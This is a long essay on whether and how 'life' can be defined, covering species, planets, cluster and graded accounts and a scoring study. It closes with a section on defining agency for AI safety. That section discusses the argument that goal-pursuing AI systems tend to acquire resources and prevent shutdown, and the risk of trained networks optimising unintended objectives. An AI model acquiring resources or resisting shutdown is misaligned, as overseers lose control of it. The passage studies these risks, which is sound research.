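Mineralogists once classified jade as a single mineral. Chemical analysis and microscopic examination later showed that jade is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Jadeite is mainly a silicate of sodium and aluminium, with a density of about 3.3 grams per cubic centimetre. Nephrite is a silicate of calcium and magnesium, usually with some iron, and its density is about 3.0. Someone who measures the density of a jadeite bead learns little about the density of a nephrite one. Cleland (2022), in *Why astrobiologists should NOT get rid of the term ‘life’*, notes that mineralogists have stopped using the word "jade". Jewellers still use it because they care about appearance and the two stones look alike.

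Cleland thinks life might turn out to be like jade, and that this would be an important discovery. She was replying to Jan Spacek, who had suggested that astrobiologists should drop the word "life" if they can't define it, and had compared life to phlogiston. Chemists introduced phlogiston, an invisible substance, to explain burning, and gave it up when it failed to explain why some metals gain weight when they burn. Cleland argues that "life" is different because it refers to things we can observe. Spacek asked in reply what we would gain or lose by deciding whether to call some complex, evolving chemistry on another planet "life". Cleland's distinction doesn't answer this, because living things may not form a category that scientists need, even if they certainly exist.

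Species are a harder case for Cleland and Chyba than jade, because biologists have a good theory of how species arise and still don't agree on a definition. Ernst Mayr's biological species concept defines a species as a group of populations that interbreed with one another and not with other groups. Horses and donkeys are separate species by this definition, since mules are nearly always sterile. But the concept doesn't apply to bacteria, which reproduce by dividing, and is hard to apply to fossils. Other biologists define species by ancestry or by ecological role.

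Interbreeding also has the wrong logical structure to define a species. If A is the same species as B, and B is the same species as C, then A must be the same species as C. But A may interbreed with B, and B with C, even if A and C don't interbreed. This happens with *Ensatina* salamanders, which live in a ring around California's Central Valley. Neighbouring populations interbreed most of the way round, but the populations at the two ends of the ring, which meet in the south, rarely do.

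Evolutionary theory explains why the definitions disagree. When a population splits, the two halves may start to look different long before they lose the ability to interbreed, or long after. So the definitions agree about horses and oaks, which separated long ago, but disagree about populations that separated recently. Evolving Thoughts' *Does life exist* describes the search for theoretical definitions of terms like "species" as generally unlikely to succeed.

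Pierce (2022), in *Life is the self-regulating conversion of thermodynamic disequilibria into directed motion*, is more optimistic and argues that biologists can define "dog" precisely by its classification, including details of its teeth, hair and DNA. But a hairless dog that has lost its teeth is still a dog, presumably because its parents were dogs. If so, teeth and hair are evidence that an animal is a dog, not requirements for being one.

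Planets are different again, because astronomers settled the definition by a vote. They had found Eris, a distant body about the size of Pluto, and had to decide whether it was a planet. In August 2006 the International Astronomical Union (IAU) resolved that a planet in the Solar System is a body that

1. orbits the Sun,
2. has enough mass for its own gravity to pull it into a nearly round shape, and
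3. has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit.

Pluto doesn't meet the third condition, so it lost its status as a planet. Critics complained that only 424 of the IAU's roughly 9,000 members voted. The first condition excludes planets of other stars, for which the IAU has a separate definition. Read strictly, the second excludes Mercury, because gravity alone doesn't account for its present shape. The third is vague, since thousands of asteroids share Jupiter's orbit.

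There is a way to make the third condition more precise. Alan Stern, who led the mission to Pluto and opposes the IAU's definition, had earlier worked with Harold Levison on a measure of how strongly a body dominates its surroundings:

Λ = kM²/a^(3/2),

where M is the body's mass, a is its average distance from the Sun, and k is a constant chosen so that a body with Λ above 1 can eventually scatter most of the small objects near its orbit. Mars has the lowest score of the eight planets, about 940, while Pluto scores about 0.003. The ratio is more than 300,000, so the astronomers were drawing their line across a very wide gap.

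But the score depends on a body's distance from the Sun. If Mars were 100 times as far away, its score would be 100^(3/2) = 1,000 times lower, or about 0.94, and it might no longer count as a planet. Many planetary scientists therefore prefer to define planets by their own properties, for example as bodies that are round and have never been stars. This would make Pluto a planet again, but it would also make our Moon one. The vote settled only what the IAU means by "planet", not which of these definitions is more useful for explaining how planets form or what goes on inside them.

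### Can a definition carry a theory?

Benner agrees with Cleland and Chyba that a definition is worthless without a theory, but thinks a definition can express one, a combination he calls a "definition-theory". *Universal Theory of Life, a debate* (Benner 2021) starts from the observation that an ordinary mixture of organic chemicals turns to tar when it receives energy, whereas a living system makes more of itself. Benner proposes that organic systems can acquire the properties we value in life only by Darwinian evolution. His theory distinguishes life by its mechanism for reproducing with errors that are themselves reproducible.

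The last condition excludes crystals. In a 2010 article, Benner used sodium chlorate as an example. Fragments of a broken crystal can seed new crystals, which contain defects. But the new crystals don't inherit the defects of the old ones, so natural selection can't act on them.

Benner can also use his theory to answer Cleland and Chyba's question about how long a space probe would have to wait to see something evolve. The probe could look instead for molecules capable of supporting evolution. A genetic molecule has to be able to change its sequence without changing its general physical behaviour. Proteins are bad at this. In sickle-cell disease, for instance, replacing one amino acid makes haemoglobin clump together. DNA is much better because the repeated negative charges along its backbone largely determine how it behaves, whatever its sequence. Benner and a colleague therefore predicted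 that any genetic molecule that works in water will have a repeating charge, which we wouldn't have known to look for from a list of familiar features.

Cleland objects that computer programs can also reproduce with heritable errors, so Benner has to add that the system must be chemical and then explain which chemical mechanisms count. She adds that his statement doesn't explain how living things sustain themselves, a question he deliberately sets aside. The term "definition-theory" also seems to her an oxymoron, since she thinks definitions analyse our concepts and theories describe the world.

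Benner considers a future in which parents could choose every useful genetic change for their children. Humans would then no longer evolve by Darwinian means, so under the definition they would no longer be life. He says we should perhaps start thinking about a better definition-theory. This is a sensible reply for someone proposing a theory, because scientists revise theories when they fail. But it means we knew those future humans were alive without using the definition.

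Cleland allows that Benner may have found a promising first principle for a future theory, comparable to Lavoisier's claim that water is a compound. They then still disagree partly about what to call it, and they also seem to disagree about how much of the theory biologists already have. *Evolution, reproduction and definition of life* objects that Cleland and Chyba appear to ignore the modern synthesis, which combines natural selection with genetics and is surely a mature theory. But the modern synthesis mostly assumes that reproducing organisms exist and explains how their populations change. It explains why mules have long ears and strong legs much better than it explains what keeps a particular mule alive.

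### Is one example of life enough?

All known organisms descend from a common ancestor, so in one respect we have only one example of life. According to Pierce, this doesn't prevent us from developing a general theory. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace proposed natural selection after studying life on a single planet, and later evidence confirmed it. Pierce argues that finding organisms on a thousand other planets would change our confidence in the theory but not the theory itself.

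He is right that a theory can start from a single example. But Darwin and Wallace had many examples of adaptation, because they could compare thousands of species that had adapted separately to different conditions. A feature that all organisms inherited from their common ancestor counts as only one example. Suppose one hypothesis says that life always uses a certain kind of molecule, and another says that it does so in half of all independent origins. If every organism on Earth inherited the molecule from one ancestor, finding it in a million species favours the first hypothesis by a factor of only 2, the same as finding it in one. If k independent origins had all produced life with the molecule, the factor would be 2ᵏ, so five origins would give a factor of 32, which is fairly strong evidence.

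Pierce's own theory illustrates the difficulty. He defines life as a self-regulating process in which molecules repeatedly change shape in one direction and so turn random heat motion into useful work. Many enzymes behave roughly like this, and the definition counts the mule as alive. But these enzymes all come from related organisms, so their number is weak evidence that life elsewhere would have to work this way.

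Benner thinks chemists can get around the problem by making other examples. His group has built DNA with six kinds of genetic letter instead of the usual four, which shows that a genetic molecule doesn't need exactly four. *Cleland & Grinspoon response to Benner* (2022) questions whether synthetic microbes provide a second example of life. Synthetic examples can refute a claim that some feature is necessary, as the six-letter DNA does. They are much weaker evidence of what life is usually like, because chemists who build them start from the life they know and choose which of its features to keep.

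### Is the standard too strict?

In *Life is hard*, a reply to Cleland and her collaborators, Smith (2016) calls their position "definitional pessimism". He objects to their assumption that a good definition gives necessary and sufficient conditions that rule out every counterexample. He argues that philosophers disagree about whether definitions must do this, and that the ideal comes from logic and the physical sciences. It might misrepresent biology, where categories are perhaps more often based on function than on structure.

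This objection weakens the argument from counterexamples but not the argument from water, which doesn't depend on such a strict standard. Someone in 1700 who said that water *usually* has most of the properties on a list would have described it more accurately, but still wouldn't have known what water was.

Smith also criticises the comparison with a time before chemistry. He instead compares biologists with planetary scientists before anyone had found planets around other stars, when they had only one planetary system to study. They did good work on it but also drew some wrong conclusions. They expected giant planets to orbit far from their stars, as Jupiter does, until astronomers found one in 1995 that orbits its star in about four days. Astronomers easily recognised it as a planet, but it showed that the Solar System wasn't typical. If life is similar, our present definitions may let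 us recognise many alien organisms and still be wrong about what they are usually like.

Smith's practical argument is stronger. The evidence that the pessimists want will take a long time, and scientists will meanwhile go on using definitions. If philosophers scold them, scientists will stop stating their definitions openly, and nobody will be able to criticise those definitions. Cleland's tentative criteria partly meet this concern, since researchers can state and criticise criteria too.

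### Working out why a definition has failed

A definition can fail for several reasons, and we would expect each of them to leave different evidence.

| Possible reason | Comparison | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| The definition lists features and misses their cause | Water before molecular theory | One mechanism explains why the features occur together and predicts the exceptions |
| The kind has a vague boundary | The age at which a boy becomes a possible bachelor | The problems are all with intermediate cases, and learning more about those cases doesn't settle them |
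| The word covers several kinds | Jade | The cases fall into groups, and discoveries about one group don't apply to the others |
| The standard is too strict | Dogs, some of which have no teeth | Every condition has exceptions, but membership still supports reliable predictions |

More than one of these could be true of life. Vagueness can't be the whole explanation, because mules are clearly alive and still cause trouble for the Darwinian definition. But it may well explain the trouble with viruses, and perhaps with the first cells. To find out, chemists could try to build a series of systems leading in small steps from simple reactions to a working cell. If their behaviour changed gradually throughout, the boundary would probably be vague. If most of the features of life appeared together at one step, that would be a good reason to put the boundary there.

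We can test whether life is like jade by checking whether self-maintenance and evolution occur separately. A red blood cell maintains itself to some extent but doesn't evolve, while a viroid evolves but doesn't maintain itself. But red blood cells come from animals and viroids depend on plants, and both animals and plants maintain themselves and belong to populations that evolve. Jadeite doesn't depend on nephrite in this way. The fatty-acid bubbles from Zürich and the self-copying programs in Tierra are better evidence, because the bubbles grow without heredity and the programs evolve without maintaining themselves. They show that the two abilities can exist apart, though only with people's help. A planet where one ability was common and the other had never appeared would be strong evidence that "life" covers two kinds. In that case, Machery would probably be right that different sciences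 will settle on different definitions. Finding both abilities in several independent biologies would make it more likely that the abilities have a common cause.

It is harder to tell whether our definitions miss the cause or our standard is too strict, because either way we would expect every list of features to have exceptions. Biologists could tell the two apart once they understood the mechanism. If the definitions had missed the cause, a condition based on the mechanism should classify all the clear cases correctly, as counting protons does for gold. If exceptions remained even then, as they do with species, the standard was too strict.

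## Working without necessary and sufficient conditions

Biologists study dogs successfully without a list of features that every dog has. A toothless dog is still a dog, and most of what they know about dogs applies to it. If definitions of life fail because the standard is too strict, we could treat life similarly. We could look for properties that usually go together, sort things by overall similarity, measure degrees of life, or stop asking which things are alive. Any of these accounts should still be open to some kind of counterexample, because we would learn nothing about the world from an account that nothing could count against.

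### Properties that go together

The philosopher Richard Boyd developed an account of natural kinds that have no essential properties. On his view, a kind is a family of properties that tend to occur together, either because having some of them makes it easier to have the others or because an underlying mechanism maintains them all. A member can lack some of the properties, and the boundary of the kind can be vague. The kind still supports inductive inference, because whatever keeps the properties together gives us a reason to expect the others once we have observed a few.

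Gánti's chemoton shows what such a mechanism might look like for life. Its metabolism, membrane and template depend on one another, so we would expect it to feed, grow and divide. A mule's cells work in roughly this way, which helps explain why the mule eats, grows and heals. It doesn't reproduce because its parents' chromosomes don't match. On Boyd's account, the mule is therefore an explainable exception rather than a counterexample.

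Dupré (2025), in *The meaning of 'life'*, gives a reason to look for mechanisms that keep properties together. Scientists tend to think that a thing needs a cause to change but not to stay the same. In a process, however, stability often needs the most explanation. If organisms are processes, it is worth asking why their properties stay together at all.

But a single mechanism probably doesn't do this in every living thing. Bacteria, oaks and rabbits regulate themselves very differently, and whether we count one mechanism or many depends on how much detail we ignore. Some properties may also occur together only because all known organisms inherited them from the same ancestor. And if having the mechanism were what made something alive, having it would be a necessary and sufficient condition for being alive, so we would be looking for a definition again.

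The philosopher Matthew Slater therefore proposed dropping the mechanism and requiring only that the cluster of properties be stable. Something with a few of the properties must be likely to have the rest, and this must remain true across a range of circumstances. Philosophers who apply a version of this to life add that the kind must be useful in science, though not necessarily for making predictions. For example, chemists trying to build a cell could use a cluster of properties as a guide.

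Mark Bedau, another philosopher, objects that cluster accounts don't explain why life has these properties and not others. Their defenders answer that this is a question for biologists, and that an account of natural kinds only has to distinguish them from arbitrary groupings. This answer seems fair for organisms that biologists can study, but less satisfactory for a search on another planet. If a probe found something with three of the properties, we would want to know whether to expect the others. Without a mechanism that explains why the properties occur together, we could only extrapolate from life on Earth, which shares a common ancestor.

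A single odd organism can't refute a cluster account. Boyd's version would be undermined if the same properties occurred together in bacteria and in rabbits for unrelated reasons, because "life" would then resemble "jade", which names two different minerals. That discovery wouldn't undermine the version without a mechanism, but finding that the properties often occur separately would. For example, if self-maintaining systems on some planet were no more likely to evolve than other systems, the cluster would be a local fact about Earth.

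### Overall similarity

Wittgenstein compared the things we call games to members of a family, who resemble one another without all sharing any one feature. In *The problem of defining life* (2026), Abbott and Persson tried to apply this idea to life with statistics. They collected about 30 criteria from textbooks and the research literature, including metabolism, growth, DNA and "purposiveness". They then chose 32 entities and classed 17 as living, all of them organisms, and eight as nonliving, including snowflakes, prions and memes. They called the other seven ambiguous: two kinds of virus, a virophage (a virus that preys on other viruses), a viroid, red blood cells, sperm, and plastids (the parts of plant cells that include chloroplasts).

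The study had no respondents. Abbott and Persson discussed the cases between themselves and gave each entity a 1 for every criterion it met and a 0 for every criterion it didn't. Some of these decisions were difficult. A mature red blood cell contains no genes, but genes controlled its development, so they could have scored it either way on "genetic control of development". (Abbott also asked 40 biologists at Lund University informally whether viruses are alive, and they split almost exactly in half.)

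A clustering program then put each entity in its own group and repeatedly merged the two groups whose merger least increased the variation within groups. This produced two main groups. One contained all 17 organisms, plus red blood cells, sperm and plastids. The other contained the eight nonliving things, plus the viruses, the virophage and the viroid. Two other clustering methods gave similar results. But some members of the two groups had similar scores. Red blood cells and sperm met 14 or 15 criteria and viruses met 12 or 13, so changing two or three doubtful scores could reverse their order.

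The researchers also looked for combinations of criteria that accounted for most of the differences among the entities. The strongest combination accounted for 55% of the variation. Every criterion contributed to it in the same direction, so it mostly measured how many criteria an entity met. This is some evidence that the properties of life cluster, but it is weaker than it looks because the 17 organisms share an ancestor and many of the criteria overlap, such as "DNA", "genes", "chromosomes" and "nucleic acids".

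Abbott and Persson next looked for criteria that separate the living from the nonliving. When they counted the ambiguous cases as nonliving, "feeding" and "homeostasis" (keeping internal conditions steady) each classified all 32 entities correctly. Feeding is therefore a necessary and sufficient condition for being alive in this sample, although they were trying to do without such definitions. But the sample omits possible counterexamples such as flames, which arguably feed, and dormant seeds, which don't.

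When they counted the ambiguous cases as living, a method that looks for the best weighted sum of the criteria classified only 14 of the 32 entities correctly, or 44%. They conclude that adding more information doesn't necessarily help to separate life from nonlife. However, calling everything alive would have been right 24 times. The correlations they report also imply that some single criteria did far better. For yes-or-no scores, the correlation between meeting a criterion and being alive is

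r = (ad − bc)/√((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)),

where a living things meet the criterion and b don't, while c nonliving things meet it and d don't. The correlation for "genes" is 0.833. With 24 living and 8 nonliving entities, the only whole numbers that give this result are a = 23, b = 1, c = 1 and d = 7:

(23 × 7 − 1 × 1)/√(24 × 8 × 24 × 8) = 160/192 ≈ 0.833.

Whether an entity has genes was enough to classify 30 of the 32 correctly. The 44% probably reflects the difficulty of estimating weights for more than twenty variables from 32 cases, not a shortage of criteria that separate the two groups.

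More seriously, the best criteria depended on how the researchers classified the ambiguous cases. Only "movement", "enzymes" and "autocatalytic cycles" (reactions that produce their own catalysts) ranked in the top five under both classifications. General criteria such as order and reproduction, which would be the most useful for recognising unfamiliar life, did badly because snowflakes are orderly and prions and viruses reproduce with help. Abbott and Persson infer that a definition fitting known organisms is unlikely to help us recognise new ones.

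A family-resemblance account allows an organism to lack several of the criteria, but an organism that the analysis grouped with nonliving things such as snowflakes would be a counterexample. Abbott and Persson want to repeat the analysis with revised criteria and entities to improve it each time. This is sensible as long as they decide the scores before they see where an awkward case falls. Otherwise they could rescore the case until it joined the right group, which would be another form of monster-barring.

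### Eight entities and six properties

A smaller example makes it easier to see what scoring can and can't do. In the table, 1 means the entity has the property now. The bubble is one of the fatty-acid bubbles from Zürich.

| Entity | Has a boundary | Consumes food or fuel | Makes its own parts | Multiplies | Carries heritable information | Adjusts to changes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
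| Bacterium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Mule | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Bubble | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Red blood cell | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Virus | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Dried tardigrade | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Candle flame | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Salt crystal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose we agree that bacteria, mules, red blood cells and dried tardigrades are alive, that bubbles, flames and crystals aren't, and that viruses are borderline. We then count something as alive if its total score across the features of life reaches a cut-off.

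| Cut-off | False inclusions | False exclusions | Is the virus alive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bubble, flame, crystal | None | Yes |
| 2 | Bubble, flame | None | Yes |
| 3 | Bubble | Tardigrade | Yes |
| 4 | Bubble | Tardigrade, red blood cell | No |
| 5 | None | Tardigrade, red blood cell | No |
| 6 | None | Tardigrade, red blood cell, mule | No |

Every cut-off produces at least two errors, and cut-offs of 2, 3 and 5 produce exactly two each, so the choice among them depends on which errors matter more. If a false inclusion is α times as bad as a false exclusion, the weighted error total is 2α at a cut-off of 2, α + 1 at 3, and 2 at 5. The total is lowest at 5 if α is more than 1, and at 2 if α is less than 1. Malaterre (2024), in *Is Life Binary or Gradual?*, notes that researchers in different fields worry about different errors. Those who look for signs of life on other planets mainly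 want to avoid announcing life where there is none, so they should prefer 5. Chemists who try to make minimal living systems mainly want to avoid overlooking one, so they should prefer 2.

The totals also treat all six properties as equally important. If we give each property a weight, the score becomes

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆x₆,

where each x is 0 or 1. With equal weights, the virus and the red blood cell tie at 3. If we double the weight of multiplying, the virus wins by 4 to 3, and if we double the weight of consuming food or fuel, the red blood cell wins by 4 to 3. Someone who thinks life is mainly about metabolism and someone who thinks it is mainly about evolution will therefore choose different weights, and nothing in the table can tell them who is right.

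Even with equal weights, the result still depends on how we divide up the properties. If we split "carries heritable information" into two columns, "has genes" and "contains nucleic acid", the virus again outscores the red blood cell, 4 to 3. In Abbott and Persson's data, metabolism, growth and response to stimuli had identical scores for every entity, so their main clustering in effect counted one property three times. They report that merging such duplicates made little difference to their results, but this wasn't guaranteed.

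Some weights classify all seven agreed cases correctly. If heritable information counts for 4, adjusting to changes for 3 and every other property for 1, a cut-off of 5 includes the tardigrade and the red blood cell (5 each) and excludes the bubble (4). But we chose these weights to get those answers, and they fail on the next case we try. A tardigrade that dried too quickly and will never revive also has a boundary and heritable information, so it scores 5. No weights can separate the two tardigrades, because they have the same listed properties. We would have to add a property, and the obvious one, being able to revive, again raises the problem of defining "can".

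The virus has every property on the list that the dried tardigrade has, and it also multiplies. As long as no weight is negative, any cut-off that includes the tardigrade includes the virus. Someone who believes that dried tardigrades are alive and viruses aren't has to change the list or score the tardigrade on what it could do with water.

### Measuring degrees of life

We could avoid choosing a cut-off by reporting the score itself. Bedau proposed a scale based on three functions (a container, a metabolism and a program). Each function can affect itself and the other two, which allows nine interactions, and a system with all nine counts as fully alive. Malaterre and Chartier, in *Beyond categorical definitions of life*, object that it isn't obvious why life should depend on these three functions, and that the scale ignores how well a system performs each of them.

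They tried to find the relevant functions in what scientists write, on the assumption that researchers publish most about the most typical and sophisticated properties of the things they study. They took 30,622 articles from 54 journals in the BioMed Central collection, mostly published between 2007 and 2012, and divided them into 943,508 paragraphs. For every pair of the 12,671 words they kept, they calculated the mutual information, which in its usual form is

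I = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b)/(p(a)p(b))].

Here a and b indicate whether each word is present in a paragraph, and the sum covers all four combinations of present and absent. If the two words occur independently, then p(a, b) = p(a)p(b) and I = 0.

Each word now had a list of 12,671 numbers that described its relations with all the words. A program sorted words with similar lists into 200 topics, and the researchers interpreted the topics by hand and arranged them in 11 categories. They set aside three categories, which covered applications, experiments and methods and contained 85 of the topics. The other eight became their "dimensions of lifeness":

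1. metabolism
2. catalysis
3. cellular structure
4. interactions with the environment and other microbes
5. interactions with plants and animals
6. interactions with humans
7. evolvability
8. genetics

Finally, they measured how closely the words for seven entities were associated with each category, taking bacteria as the standard. They used equal weights to combine the eight results into an overall degree of life. Bacteria have a lifeness of 1, and adenine, one of the components of DNA, has a lifeness of 0. In effect, for any entity x,

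lifeness of x = 1 − (distance from x to bacteria)/(distance from adenine to bacteria).

Viruses scored low on metabolism, fairly high on genetics and structure, and higher than bacteria on interactions with plants, animals and humans. Prions scored low on most dimensions, but higher on catalysis (they are proteins) and on interactions with larger organisms, in which they cause disease. In the overall ranking, prions, plasmids (small rings of DNA) and phages (viruses that infect bacteria) were near the bottom with adenine. Viruses and archaea were roughly in the middle.

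Malaterre and Chartier say that the ranking fits intuition reasonably well, although they admit that the position of archaea is surprising. That position looks wrong, because archaea are cells that feed, grow and divide, and a wrong ranking counts against a graded account. They suggest that archaea may be less sophisticated than bacteria, or that biologists have studied them less. If archaea have merely been studied less, their score depends partly on how much has been published about them, which has no bearing on how alive they are.

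The interaction dimensions cause a similar problem. Malaterre and Chartier accept that degrees of life might change if humans died out, because they think the best view of life is the one current science provides. But a bacterium in the deep sea would be just as alive without us. The formula also penalizes entities that exceed bacteria on any dimension. An entity that matched bacteria on seven dimensions and scored 1.5 on the eighth would be just as far from them as one that scored 0.5 there. Viruses may therefore have received a lower overall score because they were better than bacteria at interacting with humans.

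Malaterre's later essay describes a more promising way to measure degrees of life, by comparing how well things perform one function at a time. A mineral pore keeps chemicals together, but it can't move and controls little of what passes through. A fatty-acid bubble is more flexible, though sensitive to temperature and acidity. Adding other molecules to its membrane makes it more robust, and a modern cell membrane also has specialised channels and pumps. Chemists can test such a ranking in the laboratory, without counting words. Combining several rankings into one number would still require weights, but chemists could report the results separately. Separate results would also show how a giant virus, which stores a great deal of genetic information but depends on a host's metabolism, differs from a bacterium that has lost most of its genes.

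Intermediate cases don't prove that life comes in degrees, because there may be a sharp threshold between two of the cases we know. Malaterre answers that scientists may find new cases in the gap, and that any threshold must now lie within narrower limits than people once thought. He is right about the limits, but a scale can have both intermediate values and a threshold. Water is liquid at 10 °C, 1 °C and 0.1 °C, and measuring it even closer to zero wouldn't show that it freezes gradually. A large jump in lifeness between two very similar systems would count against a purely graded account.

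### Changing the question

In the 1970s Michael Ghiselin and David Hull argued that a species is an individual, not a kind. On their view, tigers belong together because they are parts of one historical thing, like the branches of a tree, rather than because they are similar. Some philosophers and biologists propose to treat life on Earth in the same way. "Life", with a capital L, would then name one thing, consisting of the last common ancestor of all known organisms and all its descendants. Mules are part of it because they descend from that ancestor, and flames are excluded because they don't, regardless of how they use energy.

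This turns some old disputes into questions about history. Abbott and Persson describe three hypotheses about the origin of viruses: they survive from before the first cells, they are stretches of DNA that escaped from genomes, or they are cells that lost most of their parts. They add that all three processes may have contributed. Viruses that came from cells or their genomes would probably belong to Life, but those that came from earlier replicators might not.

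If "Life" is the name of an ancestral tree, many questions about life no longer have a factual answer. Organisms that arose independently on Mars wouldn't be part of Life, and whether to call them "life" with a small l would depend on which similarities interested us. Belonging to the tree also doesn't distinguish a living mule from a dead one. The tree excludes the last common ancestor's parents and the contemporaries it probably had whose descendants all died out, although these were almost certainly alive. Someone who uses "Life" as a name can accept all this, since a name doesn't have to cover everything similar to its bearer, but then the proposal no longer explains what it is to be alive. As a claim about history, it would be wrong if known organisms turned out not to share an ancestor.

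Pluralists keep the question but let each science answer it differently, as Machery thinks they would have to. Abbott and Persson compare this with how biologists treat species. Lions and tigers can produce hybrids, and some of the females are fertile, so one could argue that they are one species. The hybrids matter to a biologist who studies how hybrids become infertile, but hardly to one who studies how lions and tigers will cope with a changing climate, because the two don't interbreed in the wild. But Abbott and Persson also think a common definition of life would help scientists, politicians and the public discuss synthetic organisms. If a chemist announces that she has made life and means only that her molecules evolve, a reader may think she has made something like a bacterium.

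Under pluralism, counterexamples can still refute each science's definition. A definition for use in astrobiology, for example, is faulty if it leads researchers to announce that a mineral is alive. Pluralism itself would lose support if a single concept explained the results of all these sciences better than their separate concepts did. Biologists don't have such a concept yet, so pluralism is reasonable for now.

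Eliminativists would drop the category altogether. *NOTHING IS ALIVE (WE ONLY SAY SO)* (2017) argues that being alive isn't a genuine property of things, and that giving it up would free us to study the properties that really are interesting. In Scientific American's *Why Life Does Not Really Exist*, Ferris Jabr likewise concludes that people invented the concept of life and drew a line at an arbitrary level of complexity. He describes two RNA molecules that Joyce and Tracey Lincoln made, which copy each other and evolve as long as someone supplies the building blocks. Joyce agreed that they met his definition but hesitated to call them alive because they hadn't invented any new behaviour. Jabr takes this as a reason to abandon all definitions of life. Joyce called this view "perfect" when Jabr explained it to him, and said that the definition was just a linguistic convenience, because the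 panel couldn't keep using the word "life" without defining it. Cleland told Jabr that denying that life has a nature was as premature as defining it.

Jabr is too quick to conclude that living and nonliving things don't really differ just because no clean line divides them. There is no exact temperature at which a bath becomes hot, but hot baths still differ from cold ones. Complexity is also a poor substitute for life. A mouse that died a minute ago is about as complex as it was before, yet it will no longer breathe, heal or run away. Scientists could describe this without the word "alive" by listing everything the mouse has stopped doing, but they would then want a word for whatever makes those things stop together.

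The best evidence against eliminativism would be successful predictions that rely on something being alive and not just on one of its separate properties. Abbott and Persson's scores provide a little evidence of this. Anything on their list that metabolized also grew and responded to stimuli, so knowing about one of these abilities was enough to infer the other two correctly. If that pattern held among organisms that didn't share an ancestor, it would be hard to maintain that "alive" describes only the way we talk.

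## Defining agency in AI safety

The word "alive" is useful if knowing that something is alive lets us predict what it can do. Researchers in AI safety, who try to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, want to make similar predictions about agents, which are roughly systems that pursue goals. One of their best-known arguments goes like this:

1. A system that competently pursues a goal tends to acquire resources and to stop people from switching it off, because both make success more likely, whatever the goal is.
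2. This system competently pursues a goal.
3. So it will tend to acquire resources and to stop people from switching it off.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives this as one reason to identify agents. Another is that goal-directed behaviour can go badly wrong in conditions a system's designers didn't expect.

Both premises depend on what "pursuing a goal" means. A thermostat doesn't stockpile fuel, so premise 1 is false if the definition includes thermostats. If the definition requires humanlike planning, premise 1 is more plausible, but premise 2 may be false of a system that is still dangerous. Safety researchers therefore need a definition that makes premise 1 true and lets them check premise 2.

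Researchers may also have to check whether a definition of agency applies to systems that nobody designed to have goals. Developers train many AI systems by repeatedly adjusting a neural network so that it earns more reward. In *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, Filan worries that this process could select a network that is itself optimising something, perhaps a quantity that has only happened to rise and fall with the reward so far. Such a network might cause unwelcome outcomes once people start using it. Filan later interviewed the researcher Evan Hubinger about this possibility on the podcast AXRP (2021). Filan would like a definition of optimisation that people could check against a program's source code, so that they wouldn't have to run a dangerous program to find out what it does.

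### Outcomes that rank high

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed measuring optimisation by how improbable its results are. We rank the possible outcomes by some standard and find the fraction f that rank at least as high as the actual one. The optimisation power, in bits, is then

log₂(1/f).

If only one outcome in 1,024 is as good as the actual one, the optimisation power is 10 bits. Filan groups this measure with other definitions under which a system optimises a quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or acted randomly.

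His first counterexample is the lid of a water bottle. Without the lid, the water would evaporate or spill. Suppose each molecule in a litre would have had an even chance of escaping. Only one outcome in 2ᴺ has all N molecules inside, so the lid scores N ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁵ bits. A chess player who finds the single best of 30 moves forty times in a row scores only 40 × log₂ 30 ≈ 196 bits. But the lid is a rigid object that somebody designed to keep water in, and it isn't optimising anything.

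Filan admits that Yudkowsky can answer this, because a lid is simpler to describe as a rigid object than as an optimiser. That reply is harder to make to Filan's other counterexample, his liver. The liver is complicated, and without it he could not earn money, so his bank balance would be much lower. It is also hard to think of anything the liver could do that would raise the balance much further. Yet it seems wrong to say that the liver is optimising his bank balance.

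One reader of the post suggested that lids and livers are products of optimisers, and that the definition really identifies things "downstream" from an optimiser. Filan replied that the definition fails at this too, because it implies that the Earth's crust is downstream from something that optimises the number of Holiday Inns.

These are all false inclusions. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan looks for false exclusions by adapting the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's thought experiments about moral responsibility. Suppose a robot keeps a room tidy while a second robot waits to take over if the first one stops. The first robot does all the tidying but makes no difference to the result, because the room would be just as tidy without it. Similar cases are plausible in software, since companies often run several copies of a program in case one fails.

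### Internal search

Filan concludes that a better theory should refer to the algorithm inside a system. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) gives a definition of this sort, on which an optimiser is a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it represents internally. This excludes the lid, which doesn't search for anything, and the liver, which doesn't internally represent a bank balance. It includes the tidying robot if the robot chooses its actions by comparing plans, whether or not another robot is waiting.

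The definition wrongly excludes programs that find the best answer directly. The lowest point of the curve y = ax² + bx + c, with a greater than 0, is at

x = −b/(2a),

and a program can use this formula without comparing any alternatives. A more important case is AlphaGo, the program that beat leading human players at the board game Go. It normally combined neural networks with a search through possible moves. But one of its networks could play at a high level without that search, as Orseau, McGill and Legg point out in *Agents and Devices* (2018). Perhaps the network had learned to do some searching of its own, but this would be hard to establish by looking at its millions of numerical weights. If it hadn't, it still reliably steered games towards victory.

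Internal search also isn't enough to make premise 1 true. A spellchecker may search a dictionary for the word that differs least from what someone typed, and it represents that objective explicitly. But it only compares spellings, so nothing would lead it to acquire resources. Hubinger's definition is about optimisers, not agents, so the spellchecker isn't a counterexample to it, but it shows that we can't simply replace "agent" with "optimiser" in the argument.

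Filan still endorsed his post when he reviewed it later. He wrote that agency is a mechanical fact about how a system works. As far as he knew, though, nobody had found a definition that avoided his counterexamples and let people identify an optimiser without running it.

### Convergence on a target

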